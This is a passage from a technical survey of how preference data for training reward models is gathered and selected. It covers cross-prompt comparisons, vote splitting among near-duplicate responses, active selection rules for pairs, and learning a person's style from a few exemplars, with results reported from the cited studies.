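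Sun and colleagues tested the idea with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on example answers. The prompts came from Anthropic's two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each setup, they trained reward models on 40,000 labels, used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and measured the quality of the picks. Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons did better than those trained on comparisons within one prompt.

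Sun and colleagues then varied how much the two responses to each prompt differed in quality, taking either the middle two or the best and worst of ten ranked responses. With the middle two, same-prompt comparisons often produced reward models that did not improve on the base model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. With the best and worst, cross-prompt comparisons made little difference. Randomly drawn pairs were about as close in quality as the middle pairs, so they expect cross-prompt comparisons to help in practice.

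### How far the case holds up

Some of this evidence is stronger than it may seem, because the tests selected among responses to a single prompt, where the constants have no effect. The reward models must therefore have learned something about responses from the cross-prompt labels, not just which prompts tend to get high scores.

However, the evaluators in these experiments were other reward models. A reward model returns a number for every prompt-response pair, so it can compare advice about a dog with a pancake recipe as easily as two recipes. The researchers also added mistakes according to the formula their theory assumes, σ(β · |Δr|). The experiments show that cross-prompt comparisons help if evaluators have a single scale for all prompts and make fewer mistakes when two responses are further apart on it. The main uncertainty is whether people have such a scale.

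More accurate labels can also be less informative. In the formula for Fisher information, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when evaluators are evenly split and about 0.01 when 99% of them agree. For the same difference in features, a comparison with 99% agreement therefore provides about a 25th as much information about the weights as an evenly split one. Shen and colleagues liken it to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player's ability. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude from their convergence result that the two options should be fairly close in reward.

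Shen and colleagues' experiments suggest a different explanation for the benefit. They compared eight ways of selecting which pairs to label, again with reward models as the evaluators. In each round, they drew 500 prompts, and each method chose from either 22,500 same-prompt pairs or 20,000 cross-prompt pairs. Cross-prompt labels made learning more efficient in most cases. The biggest gain came from selecting the pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict with the current reward model. If wide gaps were the main benefit, this method should have gained little. More likely, the responses in cross-prompt pairs differ in more features, so even a closely matched pair provides new information.

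With human evaluators, those additional differences could mislead the reward model. Suppose people generally enjoy reading recipes more than advice about neighbours, and recipes usually contain numbered steps. Cross-prompt comparisons would then favour responses with numbered steps, and the reward model might learn to score answers about the dog higher when they have them too. Same-prompt comparisons avoid this because people's interest in the topic affects both responses equally. In the example with variances of 2 and 8, three quarters of the variation in the gaps comes from the prompts, so attributing even a small part of it to the responses could cause large errors.

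### Asking people to compare across prompts

In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers and ChatGPT to compare pairs of responses, some to the same instruction and others to different instructions. They collected 2,000 judgements from crowdworkers who had passed a qualification exam and about 50,000 from ChatGPT. The material came from a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries and from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

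Their prompt for ChatGPT asked which response better answered its own instruction, and the crowdworkers judged responses on the same dimensions. That question is easier to answer than whether one would rather have a pancake recipe or advice about a dog. It may also reduce the influence of people's interest in the topic. But the reward then measures how well a response follows its instruction, rather than how much people value the response.

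People could answer the question fairly consistently. On the helpfulness data, two crowdworkers agreed 70.1% of the time when the instructions were the same and 68.8% when they differed. On the summaries, agreement fell from 69% for the same post to 62% for different posts. This drop is surprising because all the summaries belong to the same task, though comparing summaries of two different posts does require people to read both.

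When annotators compared responses to different prompts, they preferred one of them 71% of the time even if both had won their same-prompt comparison or both had lost, a preference that same-prompt comparisons could not show. In one example, a user asks why a dog without fleas keeps scratching, and the losing response suggests that the cause is dry skin and recommends a bath. Another user asks for a chilli recipe, and the losing response says the assistant can't help. The annotator preferred the advice about the bath because it at least answered the question.

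Bansal and colleagues were more surprised by pairs in which one response had won its same-prompt comparison and the other had lost. Annotators failed to prefer the winner in 48% of cases. They preferred the loser in 19% and judged the two equal in 28%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on the context of the comparison, but a simpler explanation could account for much of this result. A response that beat a terrible alternative may well be worse than one that lost to an excellent alternative, and people with stable preferences would then choose the loser.

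To train on these judgements, Bansal and colleagues extended direct preference optimisation (DPO) to pairs with different prompts. Their method, joint preference optimisation (JPO), uses the probability of the prompt and the response together. The implied reward is

β · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β · log[p(x)/p_ref(x)]

where p(x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the prompt itself, and p_ref(x) is the probability under the reference model. The first term is the reward in ordinary DPO. The second depends only on the prompt, so it plays the role of c(x) and cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. It gives the model a way to account for preferences between prompts without changing its responses, though nothing guarantees that training separates the two correctly.

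Mistral 7B trained with JPO beat the datasets' reference responses more often than Mistral 7B trained with DPO, by 5.2 percentage points for summaries and 3.3 points for helpfulness. JPO had used twice as many comparisons, but with equal amounts of data it was still 4.2 points ahead on summaries. However, ChatGPT supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, so the advantage may partly reflect ChatGPT's preferences. The crowdworkers' judgements show that people can make these comparisons, but not that training on human answers gives a better model.

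Bansal and colleagues doubt that the method works for very different instructions. For example, when one response is about cooking fried rice and the other is about stealing a neighbour's wifi, evaluators may react to the harmful request rather than the quality of the answers. They suggest comparing only responses to similar instructions. That seems sensible for human evaluators, but it reduces the differences between prompts that produce the gain in Sun and colleagues' theory.

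### Ratings as another way to compare prompts

Evaluators can also indicate the level of a response without reading two prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, have no undetermined constant. Evaluators who can mark both responses as unacceptable, as in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, provide similar information, although NVIDIA discarded those pairs.

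Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much ratings help. When a reward model trains on people's ratings of several responses to one prompt, its average squared error splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ (eᵢ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

Here n is the number of responses, eᵢ is the reward of response i minus its rating, and ē is the average of these errors. The first part depends only on differences within the prompt. The second compares the average reward, r̄, with the average rating, h̄, so it determines the constant. The researchers trained one set of models on both parts, another on both parts but with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, and another on the first part alone. They then used each model to select the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts.

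For models with 1.7 billion parameters, training on the correct averages raised the ratings of the selected responses by 0.11 points compared with shuffled averages and by 0.12 points compared with no averages. These gains are modest on a scale from 0 to 4, but they appeared with all five random seeds. The models trained without averages were slightly better at ranking two responses to the same prompt (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%). Because this accuracy is the usual test of a reward model, a developer who relied on it would have picked the model that was worse at filtering data.

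## Experiments on how many responses to show, and which

A developer can also get more comparisons from each reading of a prompt by showing evaluators more than two responses. However, the usual formula for learning from a choice among several responses relies on an assumption that people's choices often violate. When the assumption fails, the reward model can learn to prefer the response that most evaluators like less.

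### How near-duplicates split the vote

The assumption is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. In the usual formula, the sum over all the responses shown cancels, so the odds between responses A and B are

P(A chosen) / P(B chosen) = exp(r(x, A)) / exp(r(x, B))

and no other response appears in this ratio.

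*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get 50% when they are the only choices. If we add "feline", the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", so "dog" keeps its 50% and the other two get 25% each. A model that assumes IIA must keep the odds between "dog" and "cat" even, and "feline" is as good as "cat", so it wrongly predicts a third for each word.

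A reward model trained on such choices makes the corresponding mistake. Suppose 60% of evaluators want advice to talk to the neighbour about the barking dog, and 40% want advice to complain to the city. If the comparison set contains two equally good responses that advise talking and one that advises complaining, the first two get 30% of the choices each and the third gets 40%. The best-fitting rewards then put the response that advises complaining log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 points ahead of each of the others. With only one response of each kind, the one that advises talking would have been log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points ahead.

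Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen with any set of three or more responses, both with a separate reward model and with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They assume that there are two kinds of answer, that evaluators are indifferent between answers of the same kind, and that a language model generates each response in a set independently. The popular kind loses if the share of evaluators who prefer it is smaller than its average share of the responses in sets that contain both kinds. That average share is

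(q − qⁿ) / (1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ)

where n is the number of responses in a set and q is the chance that the model generates the popular kind. If q is 80%, the popular kind needs the support of more than 50% of evaluators with pairs, 66% with sets of four and 77% with sets of nine. A simple majority is always enough with pairs, because a pair that contains both kinds has one of each. With larger sets, a model that usually gives the popular answer makes it harder for that answer to win, since its supporters have more versions to divide their votes among.

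### An experiment with sets of two and four

Xu and colleagues also found this reversal in a trained reward model. They used one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the evaluators, telling it to choose a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 response in about 70% of cases, whatever the size of the set.

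The researchers built two training datasets of 800 choices each. Every choice in the first was between one GPT-3.5 response and one GPT-4 response, while the second added two more GPT-4 responses to each set. They trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and tested both on 1,000 new pairs. The reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the choices correctly. The one trained on sets of four predicted less than 50% correctly, which is worse than guessing, and tended to score GPT-3.5's responses higher.

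The single GPT-3.5 response came out ahead with 30% of the choices because the three GPT-4 responses split the other 70%, or about 23% each. The GPT-4 responses would have needed more than 75% of the choices combined to beat it.

The researchers chose the one-to-three mix to show the problem, so the experiment doesn't indicate how often real comparison sets are this lopsided. The experiment dates from 2023, but a more capable reward model would not avoid the error, because the error comes from the formula. A better model trained with the same formula would match the misleading vote shares more closely. The reversal that Maura-Rivero and colleagues produced with a third colour has a different cause. Their evaluators saw only pairs, and the third colour changed the result through the Borda scores.

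Showing evaluators pairs of responses doesn't prevent this problem with every training method. Xu and colleagues also examine inclusive learning, which treats the policy's own log-probabilities as rewards. It aims to make the policy give each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer one kind, which has ten versions. If the other kind also has ten versions, the trained policy gives the popular kind 60% of the time, as intended. If the other kind has 100 versions, this drops to 13%. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one.

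### Picking one response or ranking them all

Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice among several responses into pairwise choices, though they didn't test this. Whether it works depends on what the evaluator did.

The conversion doesn't help if the evaluator only picked a favourite. In the set with two versions of the advice to talk and one complaint, an evaluator who picks the first version shows that they prefer it to both other responses. But an evaluator who picks the second version doesn't show whether they prefer the first version to the complaint, so that comparison never enters the data. The recorded comparisons between the first version and the complaint come only from the 30% who picked that version and the 40% who picked the complaint. The complaint wins 57% of them and ends up 0.29 points ahead, the same as before.

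If evaluators rank all three responses, the error disappears because near-duplicates no longer split the vote. The 60% who want advice to talk place both versions above the complaint, so each version wins 60% of its comparisons with the complaint and gets a reward 0.41 points higher than the complaint's. OpenAI converted InstructGPT's rankings into pairs, and Halpern and colleagues note that developers often do this. The number of versions can still affect the rewards through the Borda scores.

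Ranking nine responses is a lot more work than picking one, so a developer might ask for only the best two or three. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) derives training objectives for this kind of feedback. One of them treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the evaluator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. In the example, adding the second choice is enough to correct the error, because people who pick one version of the advice to talk pick the other version next. The advice to talk ends up 0.69 points ahead.

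Tang and Feng report that their methods did better than competing ones with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, both on data like the training data and on two chat benchmarks. This is evidence that larger sets can help in practice, but it doesn't rule out vote splitting when evaluators give only their favourite, because the first choice in the series follows the same formula as in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Tang and Feng's other choice model uses the order of the responses instead of the size of the reward differences, but it would also put the complaint first. Its objective roughly counts how many responses the model ranks above the evaluator's pick. Ranking the complaint first leaves 0.9 responses above the pick on average, compared with 1.1 when it comes last.

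### When the set changes the evaluator's preferences

In all these examples, rankings solve the problem because each evaluator's preferences stay the same and only the vote shares change. But the other options shown can also influence the preferences themselves. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) cites findings that the ratio of people's choices between two options changes when researchers add a near-duplicate, a similar option, or a decoy that is clearly worse than one of the others. If a poor response makes a similar but better one look more attractive, a ranking of the whole set will reflect that effect too.

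Such effects don't necessarily make choices hard to learn. *Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017) studies rules that depend on how the options compare with one another. When the options differ along a single dimension, a learner can infer any such rule about as efficiently as it can infer the rule "pick the largest". But a standard reward model can't represent most of these rules, because it scores each response independently of the others.

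Model judges have the same weakness. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) compared how language models ranked four answers with how they ranked three of the same answers. Removing the correct answer significantly changed the order of the others, and removing a wrong answer had a smaller but noticeable effect. A developer can check a judge for this by showing it responses A and B with C, then with D, and counting how often the order of A and B reverses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) uses this test on Llama 3 judges.

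### What three options reveal that two cannot

Choices from larger sets can also reveal patterns of preference that no number of pairwise comparisons can. Suppose we want to learn whether "cat" and "feline" appeal to the same people, and the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half the population likes dogs, half likes cats, and nobody cares which word is used for a cat, then every pair of words splits the population 50 to 50. A population with unrelated tastes for the three words could produce the same splits. But when people choose among all three, 50% of the first population picks "dog" and 25% picks each of the other words, while the second population splits into thirds.

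Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. They assume that people's utilities for the options follow a multivariate normal distribution, with a mean for each option and a covariance for each pair, and that each person picks the option with the highest utility. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give the same pairwise choice probabilities. Choices among three options determine the means and covariances, except for changes of scale and origin that never affect a choice.

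The proof first works out how common each ranking of three options is. For options i, j and k,

P(i over j over k) = P(j over k) − P(j is the best of the three)

because anyone who prefers j to k either ranks i above both or likes j best. The frequencies of the six possible rankings determine the means and covariances for those three options. Combining overlapping groups of three then gives the values for a longer list.

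Knowing these correlations helps a system use a person's past choices to predict their later ones. To test this, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave each model a person's ranking of four items and had it predict which of two others the person would prefer. In a simulated population with strong correlations and equal average utilities, a standard model that assumes IIA and a model that allowed for correlations but was trained on pairs were each right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The second model was right 79% of the time when it was trained on choices among three items instead.

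The gains were much smaller with real preferences. On a dataset in which everyone ranked the same kinds of sushi, median accuracy was 68% for the model trained on choices among three and 66% for the standard model. On jokes and films, the two models' accuracies were almost always within a percentage point. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that some items in these datasets are more popular than others, which a standard model already captures. The correlations mattered more when the researchers used the models to choose a menu of two kinds of sushi. The standard model chose two kinds of tuna, which tend to please the same people. The model trained on choices among three replaced one of them with sea urchin, so more people found their favourite on the menu.

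These experiments did not include language models, and it is not clear how much of this carries over to them. The number of choices needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, so a developer could not estimate a separate correlation for every pair of possible responses. The reward model must also be able to represent the correlations. If it gives each response one score for everybody, choices among three expose it to vote splitting, and it cannot use the extra information they provide.

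### Rules for selecting a pair

Most preference datasets still consist of pairs, so the developer has to decide which two responses to compare. Active learning bases this decision on what the reward model has learned so far. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares nine selection rules in the same pipeline. For each prompt, 30 open models each write a response, and an ensemble of small networks predicts the reward for each one. The average prediction is the reward estimate, and the disagreement between the networks gives a range of plausible values. A selection rule then picks two responses, a judge model decides which is better, and the ensemble trains on the new comparisons before the next batch of prompts.

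Suppose the ensemble makes these predictions for four answers about the barking dog:

| Response | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A: Talk to the neighbour | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| B: Leave a note | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| C: Complain to the city | 0.0 | −2.0 to 2.0 |
| D: Buy earplugs | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

Three of the rules come from research on finding the best option through pairwise comparisons. InfoMax picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome. Here it picks C and D, because C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 18% to 97%. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random set of plausible rewards twice and takes the best response from each draw, usually A and B. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case chance against any rival, then adds the rival it has the lowest worst-case chance of beating, which also gives A and B.

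Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules for choosing pairs with a large difference in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the best response from one random draw and the worst from another, so it usually pairs A or B with D. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, which is A and C because A's reward could be as high as 2.5 and C's as low as −2.0.

The researchers used each rule to build a dataset from the same prompts. On each dataset, they trained a policy with DPO and a reward model, both starting from the same model with 8 billion parameters. They tested the policies on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat, and the reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The table shows the gains over the starting model in points out of 100. The researchers treat differences of at least 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models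 as significant.

| Rule | Pair selected | Responses judged per prompt | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses, and one of the other three | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain outcome | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
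| DTS | Two that may be the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its strongest rival | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | One likely to be best, one likely to be worst | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The four rules that favour large gaps gave the best policies, and three of them also gave the best reward models. DTS and MaxMinLCB did worse than random selection on both measures. They found good responses, but Melikidze and colleagues explain that comparing two good responses gives a weak training signal. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better policies than 60,000 comparisons selected at random.

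Much of the difference between the policies comes from the chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, on which DeltaQwen gained 31.6 points and random selection 7.7. Large gaps still helped on the other three benchmarks, but less, with average gains of 8.3 points for DRTS, 7.7 for DeltaQwen and 3.6 for random selection.

### The case for close comparisons

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the most informative comparisons. Their learner starts with a fixed collection of prompts, each with two responses, and decides which of these pairs evaluators should label. For every pair it estimates the difference in reward and calculates a confidence interval. If the whole interval lies above zero, the learner already knows which response is better, even if it doesn't know by how much. The greedy version of the method therefore selects the pair with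 the largest value of

D − |estimated difference|

where D is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. Suppose the interval for one pair runs from 1 to 5 and the interval for another from −0.5 to 1.5. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the learner asks about the second, although its interval is only half as wide. It then updates its estimates and repeats the process.

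Zhao and Jun give a simple example of how many labels this can save. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a reward difference of 1, and the other has a difference of 0.1. A learner that always queries the pair with the widest interval needs on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels, because it spreads them almost evenly over all the pairs. The greedy method needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1² = 200, because it stops querying the easy pairs early. Both figures omit constants and logarithmic factors.

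The researchers tested the greedy method on Anthropic's human-labeled helpful and harmless data. They trained only the last layer of the reward model, using fixed text representations from Gemma 2. Over 50 runs, the method predicted held-out choices better than five alternatives, including random selection and always asking about the smallest estimated difference. The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. The greedy method's picks scored higher on two larger reward models than those of all five alternatives. Its lead was smaller over D-optimal design, which selects comparisons that together cover many features, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

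However, choosing pairs by closeness alone can work badly. Zhao and Jun ran a simulation with 60 easy and 40 hard pairs, in which all the hard pairs differed along the same direction in feature space. The rule that always picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference used most of its labels on these hard pairs, yielded little information about the other features, and did much worse than every other method.

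*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) also favours close comparisons, based on a simulation with 100 items. Its method works like a chess tournament, repeatedly pairing items whose comparisons are hard to predict. The method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and a Bradley-Terry model trained on random pairs needed more than 17,500 to estimate the items' true values more accurately than the method did. But the simulation estimated each item's value separately, compared each item many times and included no language model, so it didn't test how well a learner scores unseen responses.

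These results conflict less than they seem to, because the learners choose between different things. Zhao and Jun's learner decides which existing pairs deserve a label, and Melikidze and colleagues' pipeline decides which two of 30 responses to pair up. In the second case, a wider gap in quality usually also means that the responses differ more in their features, which makes the comparison more informative. Take a reward model with one feature, whose true weight is 1. If two responses differ by d on that feature, a comparison between them provides this much Fisher information about the weight:

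d² · p(1 − p), with p = σ(d)

This is 0.06 when d is 0.5, 0.44 when d is 2.4, and 0.17 when d is 5. The most informative comparison is therefore one that evaluators decide the same way about 92% of the time. Two similar answers from the same model may be too close, while a good answer and a nonsensical one are too far apart.

Another difference is that people produced Anthropic's labels, whereas Melikidze and colleagues used a judge model. It scored each response separately from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average counted as the preferred one. Two good answers often differ mainly in style, and human evaluators may have consistent style preferences that these scores miss. The advantage of large gaps could therefore be smaller with human evaluators, but Melikidze and colleagues did not test this.

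### Whose responses, and how many prompts

DeltaQwen takes all its pairs from the same two models. Its reward model gained only 10.0 points, compared with 27.8 for random pairs from the whole pool. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a lack of diversity. DeltaQwen also fell behind when they trained policies with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed among the best.

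The experiment used a fixed pool of models, so it did not test whether responses from the current policy would have worked better. The case for using them still rests mainly on the earlier arguments about reward model accuracy and welfare. One practical difficulty is that a policy's responses to the same prompt become more alike as training makes it more consistent. Comparing two responses then provides less information, and picking a favourite from a larger set becomes more prone to vote splitting. Negatively correlated sampling, which makes a response less likely to be drawn if the set already contains a similar one, could help with both problems.

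The number of responses to judge per prompt is a separate decision. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses to find the best and the worst, while DeltaUCB predicts a promising pair and has only those two judged. DeltaUCB did slightly better on both measures with a fifteenth of the judging. A developer with a fixed budget for judgements could use it to cover 15 times as many prompts, but would still have to pay to generate 30 responses for each one.

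It is harder to say how many prompts a dataset needs. Reward models kept improving for longer than policies as the datasets grew, but every prompt contributed one pair, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more prompts. A direct test would compare many prompts with one pair each to fewer prompts with a ranking each, and give both designs the same amount of evaluators' time. Matching the number of comparisons wouldn't be fair, because 36,000 prompts with one pair each and 1,000 prompts with a ranking of nine responses each both give 36,000 comparisons, but evaluators would read 72,000 responses in the first case and 9,000 in the second. Without a test that equalizes time, Meta's preference for pairs and OpenAI's for rankings are both reasonable.

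### Good data for a reward model and for a policy

The best comparisons for training a reward model are not always the best for training a policy. DeltaQwen produced the best DPO policy and the worst reward model of the nine rules, so a developer who tested only reward models would have rejected it. InfoMax produced a slightly better reward model than random selection, but its policy gained only 1.6 points. DRTS and DeltaUCB did well on both measures.

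However, DPO doesn't use the reward model, so the experiment compares two uses of the same data and doesn't show whether a better reward model leads to a better policy in standard RLHF. Halpern and colleagues warn that a policy may not share the desirable properties of the reward model used to train it. Zhao and Jun's test with eight responses comes closer to how developers use a reward model, but it only selects among responses that another model has already written. They call the reward model's effect on the final policy an open question. Answering it would require training a policy against each of the competing reward models and having people judge the results.

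## Experiments that learn from exemplars

Comparing a model's responses reveals little about what a person wants if none of the responses comes close to it. This is common with personal style. Someone who writes short, blunt emails may dislike everything a model drafts for them, and picking the less bad of two drafts wouldn't bring the model much closer to their style. A few emails they wrote themselves may be better evidence of what they want.

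### Learning a person's style from a few texts

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, developed a method for such cases called DITTO. It assumes that people prefer their own texts to anything the model writes for the same prompt, and that the model gets better as training goes on. Training works as follows:

1. Briefly fine-tune the model on the person's exemplars.
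2. Have the model generate several responses to each exemplar's prompt.
3. Rank the exemplars above all the responses, and responses from later versions of the model above those from earlier versions.
4. Draw pairs from this ranking and train on them with DPO. In 70% of the pairs, an exemplar beats a response from the current model. In 20%, it beats a response from an earlier version, and in 10%, a later version's response beats an earlier one's.
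5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the updated model.

Pairing each of seven exemplars with ten model responses gives 70 pairs per round without any human comparisons. Assuming that the exemplar is the better of each pair is fairly safe for style, because a model's email rarely sounds more like the writer than the writer's own email does. It is less safe for advice about a barking dog, where the model may well write the better answer.

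Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 authors, ten who wrote emails and blog posts and ten who wrote news articles. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B for each author, using seven of that author's texts. GPT-4 then judged which of two generated texts sounded more like another text by that author. The table shows how often each method won against the others.

| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles |
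|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the exemplars | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4 with the exemplars in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Mistral 7B with the exemplars in its prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4 without exemplars | 31.9% | 19.4% |

SPIN, an earlier method, also ranks exemplars above the model's own responses, but it was designed for thousands of exemplars. DITTO's lead was statistically significant in every case except on emails and blogs against GPT-4 given exemplars.

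People also preferred DITTO's output. Sixteen participants, many of them doctoral students, each supplied four emails, then compared the methods' output on two new email tasks. DITTO won 69% of its comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning won 56%, and GPT-4 won 47% with a prompt that the participants had refined. The participants could start their exemplars from a GPT-4 draft, and on average they changed nearly half of the text, so many of the exemplars were heavily edited drafts.

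To compare labelling pairs with writing four exemplars, one of the researchers also labelled 500 pairs of Mistral's responses. Training on these pairs didn't bring the model close to DITTO's results. Pairs from a model already fine-tuned on the four exemplars worked better, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500 of them. This was only one person, but there is a plausible explanation for the result. If neither response in a pair resembles the person's writing, the choice between them provides almost no information about that writing.

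### What the model's own responses add

DITTO and ordinary fine-tuning learn from the same exemplars. The only additions in DITTO are texts by the model, which contain no information about the person, so it isn't obvious why they help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that in one case they don't. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each exemplar and lowers that of a response drawn from the current policy, π. The average effect of lowering the responses is proportional to

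Σ π(y | x) · ∇log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1. On average, this version of SPIN therefore makes exactly the same updates as ordinary fine-tuning.

DPO avoids this cancellation because it weights each pair by σ(r(response) − r(exemplar)), where r is the reward that the policy implies. A response with the same reward as the exemplar gets a weight of 0.5, and one with a reward two points lower gets 0.12, so training concentrates on responses whose reward isn't yet far below the exemplar's. Responses from earlier versions of the policy don't cancel either, because they come from a different distribution than the current policy's.

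Shaikh and colleagues' experiments show that these details matter, and that having something to rank below the exemplars is not enough. On emails and blogs, leaving out the comparisons between exemplars and responses from earlier versions of the model lowered DITTO's win rate from 70% to 64%. Generating all the responses at the start lowered it to 57%, and updating the reference model every round, as SPIN does, lowered it to 46%.

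DITTO also has drawbacks. Training took 15 minutes per author, compared with 2 minutes for fine-tuning, and some of the trained models refused to write programs. The researchers avoided this by sending programming requests to the original model, but the refusals show how far a few emails can shift a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts.

### One reward from comparisons and demonstrations

When developers have both exemplars and comparisons, they usually train on the exemplars first, and training on the comparisons can then overwrite what the model learned. Brown and colleagues instead train a single reward model on both types of feedback at once, assuming that people prefer a demonstration to whatever the agent does. Their method, LEOPARD, also accepts demonstrations of what not to do.

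The first step turns all the feedback into rankings. A comparison ranks two items. The demonstrations form a longer ranking, with good demonstrations at the top, the agent's own behaviour in the middle and bad demonstrations at the bottom. For the question about the dog, an evaluator might write one answer that advises talking to the neighbour and another that advises shouting over the fence, and the model's responses would rank between them.

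The reward model then trains on every item that ranks above something else, using the same choice formula as for comparisons and exemplars. Each item's choice set contains the item and everything ranked below it. Brown and colleagues prove that if the total loss falls below log 2 (about 0.69), the reward model puts every ranked pair in the right order. The agent then trains on the learned reward. Its new behaviour joins the middle of the ranking and supplies new comparisons, and the process repeats.

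The researchers tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks: making two kinds of robot run (Half Cheetah and Ant), crossing a grid beside a cliff, and landing a spacecraft. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward, and agents trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations. Each figure below is the average final reward over up to 16 runs. Rows that combine types of feedback use less of each type.

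| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |
| Good demonstrations first, then comparisons (usual method) | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

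LEOPARD did far better than the usual two-stage method with the same feedback, even though the table reports the two-stage method at its best setting for each task. The evidence for combining types of feedback is weaker. Adding comparisons to good demonstrations helped on two tasks and hurt on the other two, and most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The Cliff Walking results are especially uncertain because the researchers removed runs with extreme losses, including seven of the 16 for the two-stage result in the table.

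We also can't tell from the table whether an hour is better spent on demonstrations or on comparisons, because Brown and colleagues chose the amount of each type so that LEOPARD would do moderately well with that type alone. Their demonstrators were also highly skilled, which human writers may not be.

### Six types of feedback in simulation

Metz and colleagues also used simulated people in control tasks, but compared more types of feedback. In addition to comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, they tested ratings from 1 to 10, ratings of whole groups of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between two such groups. For the dog question, rating a group would mean giving one rating to all answers that advise talking to the neighbour. They trained each reward model on 10,000 items of one type of feedback, then trained agents on its rewards in ten environments.

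Ratings and comparisons of groups generally gave the best results, but demonstrations did best in the swimming robot environment. Other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons in every environment. Averaging the reward models for all six types matched the best single type in one environment, but did no better than the average type in another.

Reward models learned from demonstrations often correlated poorly with the true reward, yet an agent trained with one came close to expert performance at controlling a humanoid robot. A reward model can therefore be wrong about many options and still lead the agent to a good one. Noise reduced the correlation with the true reward less for demonstrations than for ratings and comparisons.

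These results are a reason to try other types of feedback with people, though the types may not rank the same way. Metz and colleagues gave each type the same number of items, although a person needs much longer to write an answer than to compare two. The simulated noise was also random, so it didn't account for answers that no one thinks of.

### Scoring a response against a reference

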